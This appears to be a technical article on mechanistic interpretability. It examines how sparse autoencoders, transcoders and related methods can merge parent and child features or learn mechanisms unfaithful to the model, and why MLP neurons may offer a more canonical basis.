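$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x)\,p + \mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot x)\,c.$$

The first neuron responds to all animals and writes $p$, and the second responds to dogs and writes $c$. A parent-plus-child transcoder copies these two neurons. A merged transcoder computes

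$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((p - c) \cdot x\big)\,p + \mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot x)\,(p + c).$$

On a cat, both functions return $p$. On a dog, both return $p + c$, but $f$ adds two contributions to get it while $g$ uses only the merged latent. Both transcoders have zero error on all the data, and the average L1 penalty is again 0.30 for $f$ and 0.27 for $g$. Ordinary transcoder training therefore favours merging, just as SAE training does.

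The layer has a neuron that responds to every animal, but nothing in the merged transcoder does. So the argument one could make for the SAE, that the two dictionaries were equally good descriptions of the same vectors, is weaker here.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) distinguishes describing a representation from describing a computation. A dictionary of activations can be awkward without being misleading, but a transcoder can reproduce every output through a mechanism that the model doesn't have, and may then behave differently on new inputs. Olah notes that a transcoder's mechanism can diverge only so far from the model's, because each transcoder has to produce the model's true activations after a single nonlinear step.

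Olah's own example shows that training can produce such a mechanism. The layer to be imitated computes the absolute value of each entry of its input separately, using two neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the vector $r = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on $r$ and outputs $r$. The latents for the first three entries changed direction so that they no longer fired on $r$.

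The layer does not treat $r$ specially, so the additional latent reflects only the training data. This is a trained version of the earlier example in which a network ignores a curve that its inputs happen to follow. It also closely resembles absorption, since one latent has replaced the separate latents for three features that occur together on a common input, and those latents no longer fire on that input. Olah found that the effect depends on the product of how often the input repeats and how strongly the loss rewards sparsity.

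### Matching rates of change

The two transcoders in the parent-and-child example agree on the data but respond differently to small changes in the input. On a dog, where $x = p + c$, their Jacobians, or matrices of rates of change, are

$$J_f = pp^{\top} + cc^{\top}, \qquad J_g = (p + c)\,c^{\top},$$

so that

$$J_f - J_g = p\,(p - c)^{\top}, \qquad \lVert J_f - J_g \rVert_F^2 = 2,$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. As with the merged autoencoder, the merged transcoder's output on a dog doesn't change when the animal component falls slightly.

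The merged transcoder's parent latent receives an input of exactly zero on a dog, and this calculation treats the slope of ReLU there as zero, as software usually does. The result doesn't depend on that convention, because changing the latent's encoder from $p - c$ to $p - 1.1c$ makes its input on dogs negative without changing any output on the data or the difference between the Jacobians.

Olah therefore suggests adding a penalty on $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$, where TC stands for the transcoder. Computing it directly would be very expensive. In Gemma-2-2B, each Jacobian would have more than five million entries for every token. But if $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one, then

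$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v \rVert^2 = \lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2.$$

Standard software can compute the product of a Jacobian and a vector without building the whole matrix, so an estimate from a few random vectors takes little computation. For a dog input, the difference between the two products is $p\,(v_p - v_c)$, where $v_p$ and $v_c$ are the components of $v$ along $p$ and $c$. Its squared length averages 2, which is the correct value.

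The penalty can favour the parent-plus-child transcoder, partly through its effect on cats. Chanin and colleagues' path between the two dictionaries has encoder directions $p - \delta c$ and $c$, and decoder directions $p$ and $c + \delta p$. For any $\delta$ below 1, the parent latent still fires on dogs, however weakly, and the transcoder's Jacobian there exactly matches the layer's. Training on dogs alone could therefore end very close to the merged transcoder. Including cats prevents this because, on a cat, the parent latent responds to changes along $c$ while the layer's own parent neuron does not, so the squared difference between the Jacobians is $\delta^2$.

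Cats make up 20% of inputs, so the average Jacobian penalty along the path is $0.20\,\delta^2$. The L1 penalty, by contrast, decreases as $\delta$ grows. If the two have equal weight, their sum is lowest at $\delta \approx 0.11$, where the parent latent fires at 0.89 on dogs instead of 1. More weight on the Jacobian penalty reduces $\delta$ further but never to zero, because for small $\delta$ the decrease in the L1 penalty is proportional to $\delta$, while the Jacobian penalty is proportional only to $\delta^2$. A penalty on the number of active latents would not have this problem, since partial merging leaves that number unchanged.

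Olah's experiment had a similar result. Jacobian matching removed the latent for the repeated input but left the latents for its three entries slightly rotated. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and one small example can't show how well the method would work in a language model.

The transcoder that Jacobian matching favours depends on the layer. If the layer's own neurons had computed $g$, the same penalty would have favoured merging. Jacobian matching also relies on how the layer responds to inputs slightly different from any in the data, such as a dog that is a little less of an animal. These responses may play no part in the model's normal operation.

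### Why an exact match is the wrong goal

A transcoder can reduce the Jacobian penalty without learning the right mechanism. Olah observed latents with large weights and very negative biases. They barely fire, so they add little to the L1 penalty, but their steep slopes adjust the Jacobian. The tanh penalty discourages this because, compared with L1, it penalizes weakly active latents more relative to strongly active ones.

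Superposition is a more basic obstacle. Suppose a layer computes one feature with ten neurons, each of which also helps to compute other features. When the feature is present, all ten neurons are active, and each makes the output sensitive to changes in its own input direction. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones for other things these neurons help to represent, as a side effect of sharing neurons. To match the small components, a transcoder would need active latents for features that are absent from the input, which would make its description less sparse.

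A sparse transcoder can't match all the derivatives in the MLP's Jacobian. Each active latent contributes a matrix of rank 1 to the transcoder's Jacobian, so its rank can't exceed the number of active latents. In transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian, nearly all of it due to latents that copy individual neurons. The limit on rank doesn't fully explain this low similarity, because in late layers, keeping as many of the MLP's own neurons as there were active latents gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

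Larger transcoders may not help either. Lindsey and colleagues found that the match appeared to get worse as transcoders grew. They propose replacing latents with units that each apply a small linear transformation to the input,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x,$$

where $\phi$ is an activation function that determines how strongly unit $t$ is active, and $U_t$ and $V_t$ are its matrices. With equal numbers of active units, these matched the Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. But such a unit has no fixed direction that it writes, so it can't serve as a feature. Lindsey and colleagues intend to combine these units with a separate dictionary such as an SAE, which would bring back the original question of which dictionary to choose.

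### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder can depart further from the model's mechanism, because a latent in one layer can directly supply a later layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a hand-built network with two MLPs. The network takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first two differ from each other and the last two do too. Four neurons in the first MLP make the two comparisons, and one neuron in the second MLP combines the results.

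The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly without activating any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and the other four detected that one of the comparisons had failed. These eight latents wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. In the network itself, however, removing the single neuron in the second MLP destroys the answer. A separate transcoder for that layer did learn to combine the intermediate results.

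The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. Once a latent is active, writing to further layers adds little to the penalty. If it writes equally strongly to $N$ layers, the length of its combined decoder vector grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so writing to four layers only doubles the length. Using a new latent in each layer would add more to the penalty. One suggested remedy is to sum the decoder lengths across layers, so that the penalty grows with $N$.

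Absorption can happen across layers in the same way. Suppose one layer detects dogs and cats, and the next uses these results to compute "animal". A cross-layer latent for dogs can write $p$ directly to the second layer's output, so the second layer's animal latent doesn't have to fire on dogs. If it doesn't fire, the latents would hide a real step in the network's computation, in which the second layer computes "animal" from "dog".

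Language models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while separate transcoders trained jointly had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers estimated how much each layer's latents contributed to the most likely next token. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers, but with separate transcoders it was spread fairly evenly over all layers.

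Different kinds of transcoder can give different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Separate transcoders revealed latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with latents for forms of "sell" to produce "sell". On newly written prompts, the verb latents fired for 11 of 20 verb lists and for none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer transcoder, which suggested that the model was simply looking up a memorised text.

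The steering results support the first explanation, since the verb latents affect text that the model can't have memorised. The results don't rule out a memorised shortcut alongside the general mechanism. The researchers accept that the cross-layer account might be right in this case, because nobody knows the model's true circuit. The hand-built network is stronger evidence that the objective can reward the wrong mechanism, but with only 16 inputs, a lookup table can be unusually small.

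## Penalising attributions and connections between features

The losses for output-trained SAEs and transcoders depend on what the active latents add up to and on a penalty for how strongly they fire, but not on how much each latent contributes to later computation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposes changing this with a method called attribution dictionary learning. The method treats a feature as both a representation of something in the text and an action that changes what the model predicts. It aims to make features sparse in both roles, so that few are present in any one input and few affect any one prediction.

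The proposal measures a latent's effect by its attribution. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation vector $x$, which lists the rates at which that loss changes with each entry of $x$. A latent with activation $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ then has the attribution $z_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$. This is a linear estimate of how much the latent adds to the prediction loss, or takes away from it. The full training loss is

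$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| + \alpha \sum_i |z_i\,(d_i \cdot g)| + \beta\,|(x - \hat{x}) \cdot g|.$$

The reconstruction error and the penalty with weight $\lambda$ come from the loss of an ordinary SAE. The penalty with weight $\alpha$ favours explanations in which few latents matter to the prediction. The last term stops the SAE from lowering that penalty by omitting important information from the reconstruction. Suppose $g \cdot p = 2$ and $g \cdot c = 3$ on a dog. An SAE that dropped $c$ would reduce the total attribution from 5 to 2, but the missing 3 would appear in the last term.

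Anthropic's researchers tried this loss on a one-layer transformer. The features seemed about as good as ordinary ones, but the researchers considered the test too short to be conclusive. A researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later described sparsity penalties on attributions as very brittle, because training depended heavily on the exact settings. That experience came from a project on decomposing weights, where many other things could have gone wrong, so it may not apply to SAEs.

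### Why the penalty does not undo merging

Even if training went smoothly, the attribution penalty would not favour the parent-plus-child dictionary $\{p, c\}$ over the merged dictionary $\{p, m\}$. On a cat, both dictionaries use $p$ alone, so their attributions are equal. On a dog, $\{p, c\}$ has the attributions $g \cdot p$ and $g \cdot c$, while the merged dictionary has the single attribution $g \cdot (p + c)$. By the triangle inequality,

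$$|g \cdot p| + |g \cdot c| \;\ge\; |g \cdot (p + c)|.$$

The number of non-zero attributions satisfies the same inequality. The merged latent has at most one, and none if $g \cdot p$ and $g \cdot c$ are both zero.

The table gives three cases. The average penalties assume that $g$ is the same on cats and dogs, and leave out the weight $\alpha$.

| Gradient | Attributions on a dog, $\{p, c\}$ | Attribution on a dog, $\{p, m\}$ | Average penalty, $\{p, c\}$ | Average penalty, $\{p, m\}$ |
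|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g \cdot p = 2$, $g \cdot c = 3$ | 2 and 3 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| $g \cdot p = 2$, $g \cdot c = -3$ | 2 and −3 | −1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| $g \cdot p = 2$, $g \cdot c = 0$ | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the two effects have the same sign, the attribution penalty is the same for both dictionaries, and the ordinary sparsity penalty favours merging. When the effects have opposite signs, the attribution penalty itself favours merging. This could happen if "animal" made a certain prediction more likely and "dog" made it less likely. The merged latent then has one weak effect in place of two strong ones that nearly cancel. Gradient descent would also lead to the merged dictionary, because the total attribution on a dog in this case is $5 - 4\delta$ along Chanin and colleagues' path between the dictionaries, which falls steadily from 5 to 1.

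Adding more targets doesn't help. We could replace the prediction loss with many later quantities, such as every neuron in the next layer, and give each its own gradient $g_k$. Summing the inequality over all of them gives

$$\sum_k \big(|g_k \cdot p| + |g_k \cdot c|\big) \;\ge\; \sum_k |g_k \cdot (p + c)|.$$

The merged dictionary has a strictly lower penalty if the parent and child have opposite effects on at least one target, which becomes more likely as the number of targets grows.

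The result also holds for other penalties that are never larger for a combined effect than for its parts added together, such as the tanh penalty used for cross-layer transcoders. A penalty on squared attributions can favour separate latents. With effects of 2 and 3, it is $4 + 9 = 13$ for the separate latents and 25 for the merged one. But it also favours spreading an effect over many latents, which is the opposite of sparsity, and it still favours merging when the effects are 2 and −3.

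The derivation assumes that both dictionaries reconstruct $x$ exactly and that attribution is linear in each latent's contribution. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to $x$. Both dictionaries describe the same line, so the inequality still holds with the averaged gradient in place of $g$. The inequality can fail if we measure effects by removing latents. Suppose a reader outputs 1 when $p$, $c$ or both are present. For a dog, removing $p$ or $c$ alone then changes nothing, but removing $m$ lowers the output to 0. A penalty on these measured effects would favour $\{p, c\}$.

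The argument also doesn't apply to a penalty on the connection graph as a whole, because such a penalty counts each connection once, however many inputs use it. With the merged dictionary, a reader that uses "animal" needs connections from both $p$ and $m$, although only one of them is active at a time.

### Selecting latents by their effect

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, took up the idea that features are both representations and actions, but kept the gradient out of the loss because they found that including it tended to be unstable and expensive. Their Gradient SAE is a TopK SAE with a different rule for choosing which latents to keep. It ranks them by

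$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot g|\big)$$

and keeps the $k$ highest, where $\beta$ now sets the influence of the gradient. Training then minimises the ordinary reconstruction error. Since only the selected latents learn from each input, the dictionary gradually shifts towards directions that affect the prediction. The value $\beta = 100{,}000$ sounds extreme, but $|d_i \cdot g|$ averaged only 0.00002 to 0.00003 in the samples they measured, so the gradient typically counted two to three times as much as the activation alone.

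There was good reason to use the gradient, because the effect of a disturbance on GPT-2's prediction loss could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the disturbance's direction, and its size predicted the effect only weakly. With 32 active latents at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, 34% of the Gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an output-trained SAE. Gradient SAEs also disturbed the model's predictions slightly less than TopK SAEs did.

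The largest difference was in steering. Olmo and colleagues added a latent's direction to the activation vector and measured how much this raised the probability of the tokens the direction points to most strongly. The average increase was more than five times as large for Gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, mainly because fewer of the Gradient SAEs' latents had no effect. Human raters found the two kinds of latent about equally interpretable.

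Stronger steering doesn't mean less merging, however. With $g \cdot p = 2$ and $g \cdot c = 3$, a unit-length step along $m$ changes the output by $5/\sqrt{2} \approx 3.5$, compared with 3 for a step along $c$, so the merged latent steers more strongly. The selection rule also ranks it above either separate latent. If the effects are instead 2 and −3, the merged latent has little net effect and could lose its place to an unrelated latent. Gradient-based selection could therefore encourage or discourage merging, depending on whether the two effects have the same sign. Olmo and colleagues did not measure absorption. They found that the Gradient SAE's directions were more similar to one another than those of the other SAEs, and left open whether this meant more feature splitting.

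### Jacobian SAEs

An attribution to the prediction loss says little about the steps in between. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, instead penalised the connections across a single MLP. They train one SAE on the MLP's input $x$ and another on its output $y$, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial z^{\text{in}}_j}.$$

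Each $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which an output latent changes with an input latent. With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. But both SAEs keep only $k$ latents active, so at most $k^2$ entries are non-zero, or 1,024 for $k = 32$. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications. In one test, training a pair with the penalty took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

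In Pythia-410M, setting $\lambda$ to about 0.5 made the Jacobian much sparser and only slightly harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. The L1 penalty mostly removed small connections. It could in principle have shrunk all the entries without making them sparser, but measures dominated by the largest entries barely changed. One strong connection that remained links two latents that both fire on pieces of negative contractions, such as "didn" just before "'t".

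A small derivative doesn't guarantee that a large change would have a small effect. Farnik and colleagues checked this by lowering an input latent's activation by 1, where the median activation was 2.5. The derivative correctly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs. They also found that the Jacobians were much sparser in trained models than in copies with randomised weights, and that the penalty made more of a difference in the trained models. This is better evidence than an interpretability score, which can be equally high for a network that has learned nothing. It suggests that sparse connections reflect something the model learned, but not that the latents at either end are the right ones.

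Farnik and colleagues cite absorption as a reason to look beyond activations, but they did not test whether their method reduces it. The running example suggests that it need not. In the example's two-neuron layer, one neuron responds to animals and writes $p$, and the other responds to dogs and writes $c$. If both SAEs use $\{p, c\}$, a dog has two connections of strength 1, from parent to parent and from child to child. If both use $\{p, m\}$, it has one connection of strength 1, from $m$ to $m$. Merging on only one side gives a total of 1.41. A cat has one connection of strength 1 in every case. The average total is therefore lower with merging on both sides (0.25) than without merging (0.30), even though the layer computes the parent and child separately. In a real TopK SAE, another latent might fill the slot that merging frees, and its connections would add to the total. Matching the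 layer's own Jacobian, as Olah suggested for transcoders, can favour the parent-plus-child dictionary here, whereas making the Jacobian sparse favours merging.

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) independently tested Jacobian SAEs on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters. Its benchmark cuts the connections between two SAEs, weakest first, and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original as more are cut. Across the four MLPs combined, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary TopK SAEs. They did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. They also could not be trained effectively across a whole transformer block, which includes the attention heads.

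### A basis taken from the whole dataset

The Local Interaction Basis (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) does not penalise each input separately. It starts at the last layer and works backwards. At each layer, it applies PCA, drops directions along which the activations hardly vary, and rescales the others to equal variance. It then combines the Jacobians to the next layer's features across the dataset and finds the singular vectors of the result, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the next layer responds to them. It drops the directions that produce no response. For the ten neurons that compute a square, it would discard the nine unused directions and keep the right one.

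This worked well on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add numbers modulo 113 (taking the remainder after division by 113). In the middle layer, PCA found about 14 features that later computation did not seem to use, compared with 3 for the new basis. In small networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, about 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. At each layer, a single direction separated animals from vehicles, and in the last layer it did so almost as well as the network's own output. When the researchers set the value along this direction to the average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

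The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the connections before the model's loss rose by 0.1, but they could remove almost as many with PCA. The method's features were no easier to interpret than PCA's. The clearest ones tracked a token's position in the text, and PCA found similar features.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the cause is their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which rules out superposition. The parent and child show another problem with choosing perpendicular directions, which arises even when the layer has enough dimensions for all its features. Suppose the next layer has two outputs, $p \cdot x$ and $c \cdot x$. The Local Interaction Basis then returns the principal components, which are roughly $p + 0.25c$ and the direction perpendicular to it. This basis takes later computation into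 account, but it contains neither of the directions the next layer uses.

### Connections that stay the same for every input

In a Jacobian SAE, an output latent can depend on a few input latents for one token and a different few for the next. Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders are stricter: two latents are either always connected or never connected. Each connection has a learned switch that is 0 or 1, and training penalises the number of switches that are on. A later latent receives contributions only through connections that are switched on. Because this penalty applies to the whole graph, the inequality for individual inputs does not apply here.

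An early experiment on Pythia-70M trained such transcoders together with SAEs for the attention layers. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew, but it remained poor even with every connection open, because errors accumulated from layer to layer. Many latents never fired. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per latent, many latents and connections made sense, but the researcher doubted that they offered much more insight than the strongest connections between ordinary SAEs. Feature splitting also persisted. A later latent might need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat", where a single connection from "animal" would have been enough. With so many dead latents, the experiment is a weak test of the idea, but it shows that a penalty on connections doesn't automatically produce the general latent that would simplify the graph, at least while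 other parts of the loss still reward sparse activations.

Fillingham and colleagues tried to simplify connections by sharing latents between layers. In their Staircase SAEs, each layer's dictionary contains all the latents from earlier layers plus a new group. A feature that passes through several layers unchanged can therefore keep the same latent. On the toy model, these SAEs scored 63% better than TopK SAEs across whole transformer blocks when the researchers divided each score by the number of possible connections, but 29% worse without this adjustment. In the last block, a Staircase pair has 20 times as many possible connections as a TopK pair, so its absolute score was 126% worse but its relative score was 89% better. The reported 39% improvement on GPT-2 Small is also a relative score, so it doesn't establish that the model's behaviour depends on fewer connections.

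In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) encourage simple connections without penalising connections. At each layer, 32 active latents predict the next layer's activation vector. The next layer's encoder turns this prediction into a sparse code, and the loss compares that code with the one for the true vector. Training starts with the last layer, which learns to preserve the model's output, and proceeds backwards.

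Kaneko and colleagues measured how concentrated the connections were by multiplying one layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder. In GPT-2 Small, a latent's five strongest connections made up 49.5% of its total connection weight on average, compared with 20.6% for standard SAEs. They acknowledge that this measure overlaps with the training objective, and they rely more on interventions. Across eight models, with the overall change in the model's output held equal, their latents steered sentiment and truthfulness more effectively than those of seven other methods in 15 of 16 comparisons.

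We can't tell from any of this whether the latents are merged. The loss depends only on the predicted vector, so two dictionaries that predict the same vector have the same loss. The concentration measure can also be equal for both. Suppose the next layer leaves $p$ and $c$ unchanged. If both layers use $\{p, c\}$, each latent connects only to its counterpart. If both use $\{p, m\}$, the parent's encoder direction is $p - c$, perpendicular to $m$, and the merged latent's encoder direction is a multiple of $c$, perpendicular to $p$. Each latent again connects only to its counterpart, so merging the same features at every layer gives connections as simple as keeping them separate.

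## What nonlinearities fix: the neuron basis

A penalty on connections can leave parent and child merged because it acts on latents, which researchers can redefine without changing the model. Researchers have much less freedom to redefine the model's own neurons. Each MLP applies a nonlinear function to every neuron separately, so most changes of basis just before that function alter what the layer computes.

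### Which changes of basis survive a ReLU

A simple MLP computes

$$y = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x).$$

Without the ReLU, we could replace $W_1$ with $MW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2M^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $M$ and get the same output. The same trick turns the parent-plus-child dictionary $\{p, c\}$ into the merged dictionary $\{p, m\}$, where $m = p + c$. With the ReLU in place, the two replacements cancel for every $W_2$ and every input to the neurons only if

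$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Mz) = M\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

Very few matrices meet this condition. Let $z$ have a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Column $j$ of $M$ must then equal its own ReLU, so $M$ has no negative entries. If entry $k$ of $z$ changes from zero to a small negative number $-t$, the right-hand side is still column $j$, because ReLU sets the negative entry to zero. On the left-hand side, row $i$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(M_{ij} - tM_{ik})$, which is smaller than $M_{ij}$ if both entries are positive. Each row can therefore have only one non-zero entry, so $M$ can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. A ReLU layer's neurons are therefore canonical in the limited sense that only their order and scale are left open.

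Take the layer from the discussion of transcoders, which has one neuron for animals and one for dogs:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x)\,p + \mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot x)\,c.$$

Rotating the two neurons by 45 degrees gives a layer whose neurons read and write the directions $(p - c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. Without ReLU, both layers would return any combination of $p$ and $c$ unchanged. With ReLU, the input $p - c$ produces $p$ in the original layer and $p - c$ in the rotated one, so the rotation changes the function.

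However, $p - c$ would be an animal with a negative amount of "dog", which never occurs in the example. The two layers give exactly the same outputs on the three inputs that do occur ($0$, $p$ and $p + c$), but their neurons behave differently. In the rotated layer, one neuron fires only on animals other than dogs, and the other fires on all animals, twice as strongly on dogs. A researcher can tell the two layers apart from their weights, but not from their outputs on the data.

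The vectors that pass between layers have no such preferred coordinates. They form the residual stream, a running sum of vectors. Every attention head and MLP adds its output to this sum, and later components read from it through matrices. If we rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to match, the model's predictions stay the same. This also holds in models such as Llama, which divide the vector by its overall size before each component reads it, because rotation doesn't change that size.

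Arora, Wu and colleagues found that this difference matters in practice (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). They looked in Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of entries of the MLP's output vector. The output is a fixed linear function of the neurons' activations, so the two kinds of circuit differ mainly in the choice of coordinates.

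### What the identifiability theorems assume

The argument about $M$ compares layers that differ by a change of basis, so it leaves open whether two networks could compute the same function with unrelated neurons. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that mathematicians have answered this question for some smooth activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, but have only partial results for ReLU. One complication is that $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, so a pair of ReLU neurons can add up to a linear function. Three such pairs, for $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1 + z_2$, can cancel out completely, because $z_1 + z_2 - (z_1 + z_2) = 0$.

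Kohn and colleagues prove new results for networks without bias terms whose activation function $\sigma$ is a polynomial. If two layers with different neurons always gave the same output, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of terms $\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$ that is zero for every $x$. If the terms are linearly independent, every coefficient in the sum must be zero, so the two layers must have the same neurons.

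Independence requires $\sigma$ to be sufficiently nonlinear. Squaring is not enough, since

$$(p \cdot x)^2 + (c \cdot x)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((p + c) \cdot x\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big((p - c) \cdot x\big)^2,$$

and a layer that squares two neurons and adds the results is therefore unaffected by a 45-degree rotation. Kohn and colleagues' results hold for almost every polynomial of high enough degree. For 20 different linear functions, enough to compare two layers of ten neurons, one of their bounds asks for degree 1,199. Their results for deep networks also need the degree to grow from layer to layer, apart from some special cases. Language models don't use such functions, so the theorems support the general idea that nonlinearity determines the neurons but don't establish it for any particular model.

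*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron identifiability" differently, to mean whether the same neuron takes on the same feature in separate training runs. In an ordinary layer, which feature a neuron takes on depends on the random initial weights. Bürgin and colleagues study layers with a built-in asymmetry, such as some weights held at fixed random values, and calculate how large a neuron's weights must become for it to compute another neuron's feature.

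They found that neurons can remain interchangeable on the data even after the asymmetry has ruled out every exact reordering. For instance, a neuron with no connection to one pixel may be able to recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels. For ReLU, their analysis assumes that the data include enough inputs whose negatives also occur. The parent-and-child data violate this assumption because neither $-p$ nor $-(p + c)$ occurs, so $\mathrm{ReLU}((p - c) \cdot x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}((p - 2c) \cdot x)$ are the same function on these data despite their different weights.

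### Readers that compute a quadratic function

A nonlinear reader can also single out directions in the activation vector it receives. The simplest case is a reader that computes $x^{\top}Bx$ for a symmetric matrix $B$. Such a matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

$$x^{\top}Bx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

In these coordinates, the reader's output is a sum of terms that each depend on only one coordinate. If all the eigenvalues differ, the eigenvectors are fixed except for their sign and order. If two are equal, we can rotate their eigenvectors freely in the plane they span, as with the sum of two squares above.

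The eigenvectors depend on what the reader computes. For $3(p \cdot x)^2 + (c \cdot x)^2$, they are $p$ and $c$. For the product $(p \cdot x)(c \cdot x)$, which is non-zero only on dogs, they point along $p + c$ and $p - c$. One of these is the direction of the merged latent, $m$. But no single quadratic reader can have $p$ and $m$ as its only eigenvectors, because they aren't perpendicular.

This uniqueness depends on holding angles fixed. If all the eigenvalues are positive, we can stretch the space until they are equal, and then every set of perpendicular directions works equally well. A model's predictions don't determine which angles are right, as Roeder and colleagues' theorem implies for the last layer.

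Two readers can together fix the directions without any assumption about angles. Suppose one computes $2((p - c) \cdot x)^2 + (c \cdot x)^2$ and the other computes $((p - c) \cdot x)^2 + 3(c \cdot x)^2$. Then $\{p, m\}$ is the only pair of directions, up to scale and order, for which neither output contains a product of the two coordinates, even though neither $p$ nor $m$ is an eigenvector of either reader. A different pair of readers could select $\{p, c\}$. With three or more readers, usually no single pair of directions works for all of them, and describing them all together takes more directions than the space has dimensions.

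Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) apply the quadratic analysis to real networks in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. In a bilinear layer, each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input, so any fixed linear combination of the layer's outputs has the form $x^{\top}Bx$. The eigenvectors of these matrices revealed simple, interpretable structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. But each combination has its own $B$, and therefore its own eigenvectors, so the method gives a separate basis for each combination a researcher examines rather than one for the whole layer.

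The neurons in most current language models are nearly bilinear when strongly active. Each has two weight vectors, "gate" and "up", and multiplies $\text{up} \cdot x$ by a smoothed ReLU of $\text{gate} \cdot x$. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that such a neuron responds mainly to the sum of the two vectors when its activation is positive and to their difference when it is negative, so they count each neuron as two units. If the gate vector is $p$ and the up vector is $c$, the neuron detects dogs and responds to the input direction $p + c$.

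### Circuits made of neurons

Canonical neurons would be of little use if every behaviour involved most of them. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement, where a model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the choice of verb and took the top ones as the circuit. They then set all the other neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages.

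About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which is roughly the number of SAE latents needed. Much of the improvement over earlier work came from a better estimate of each neuron's effect. Agreement is a simple task with template sentences, but Arora and colleagues also studied a harder task, naming the capital of the state that a city is in. They found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as identifying the state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the answer.

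*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured sparsity on general text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected blocks raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.
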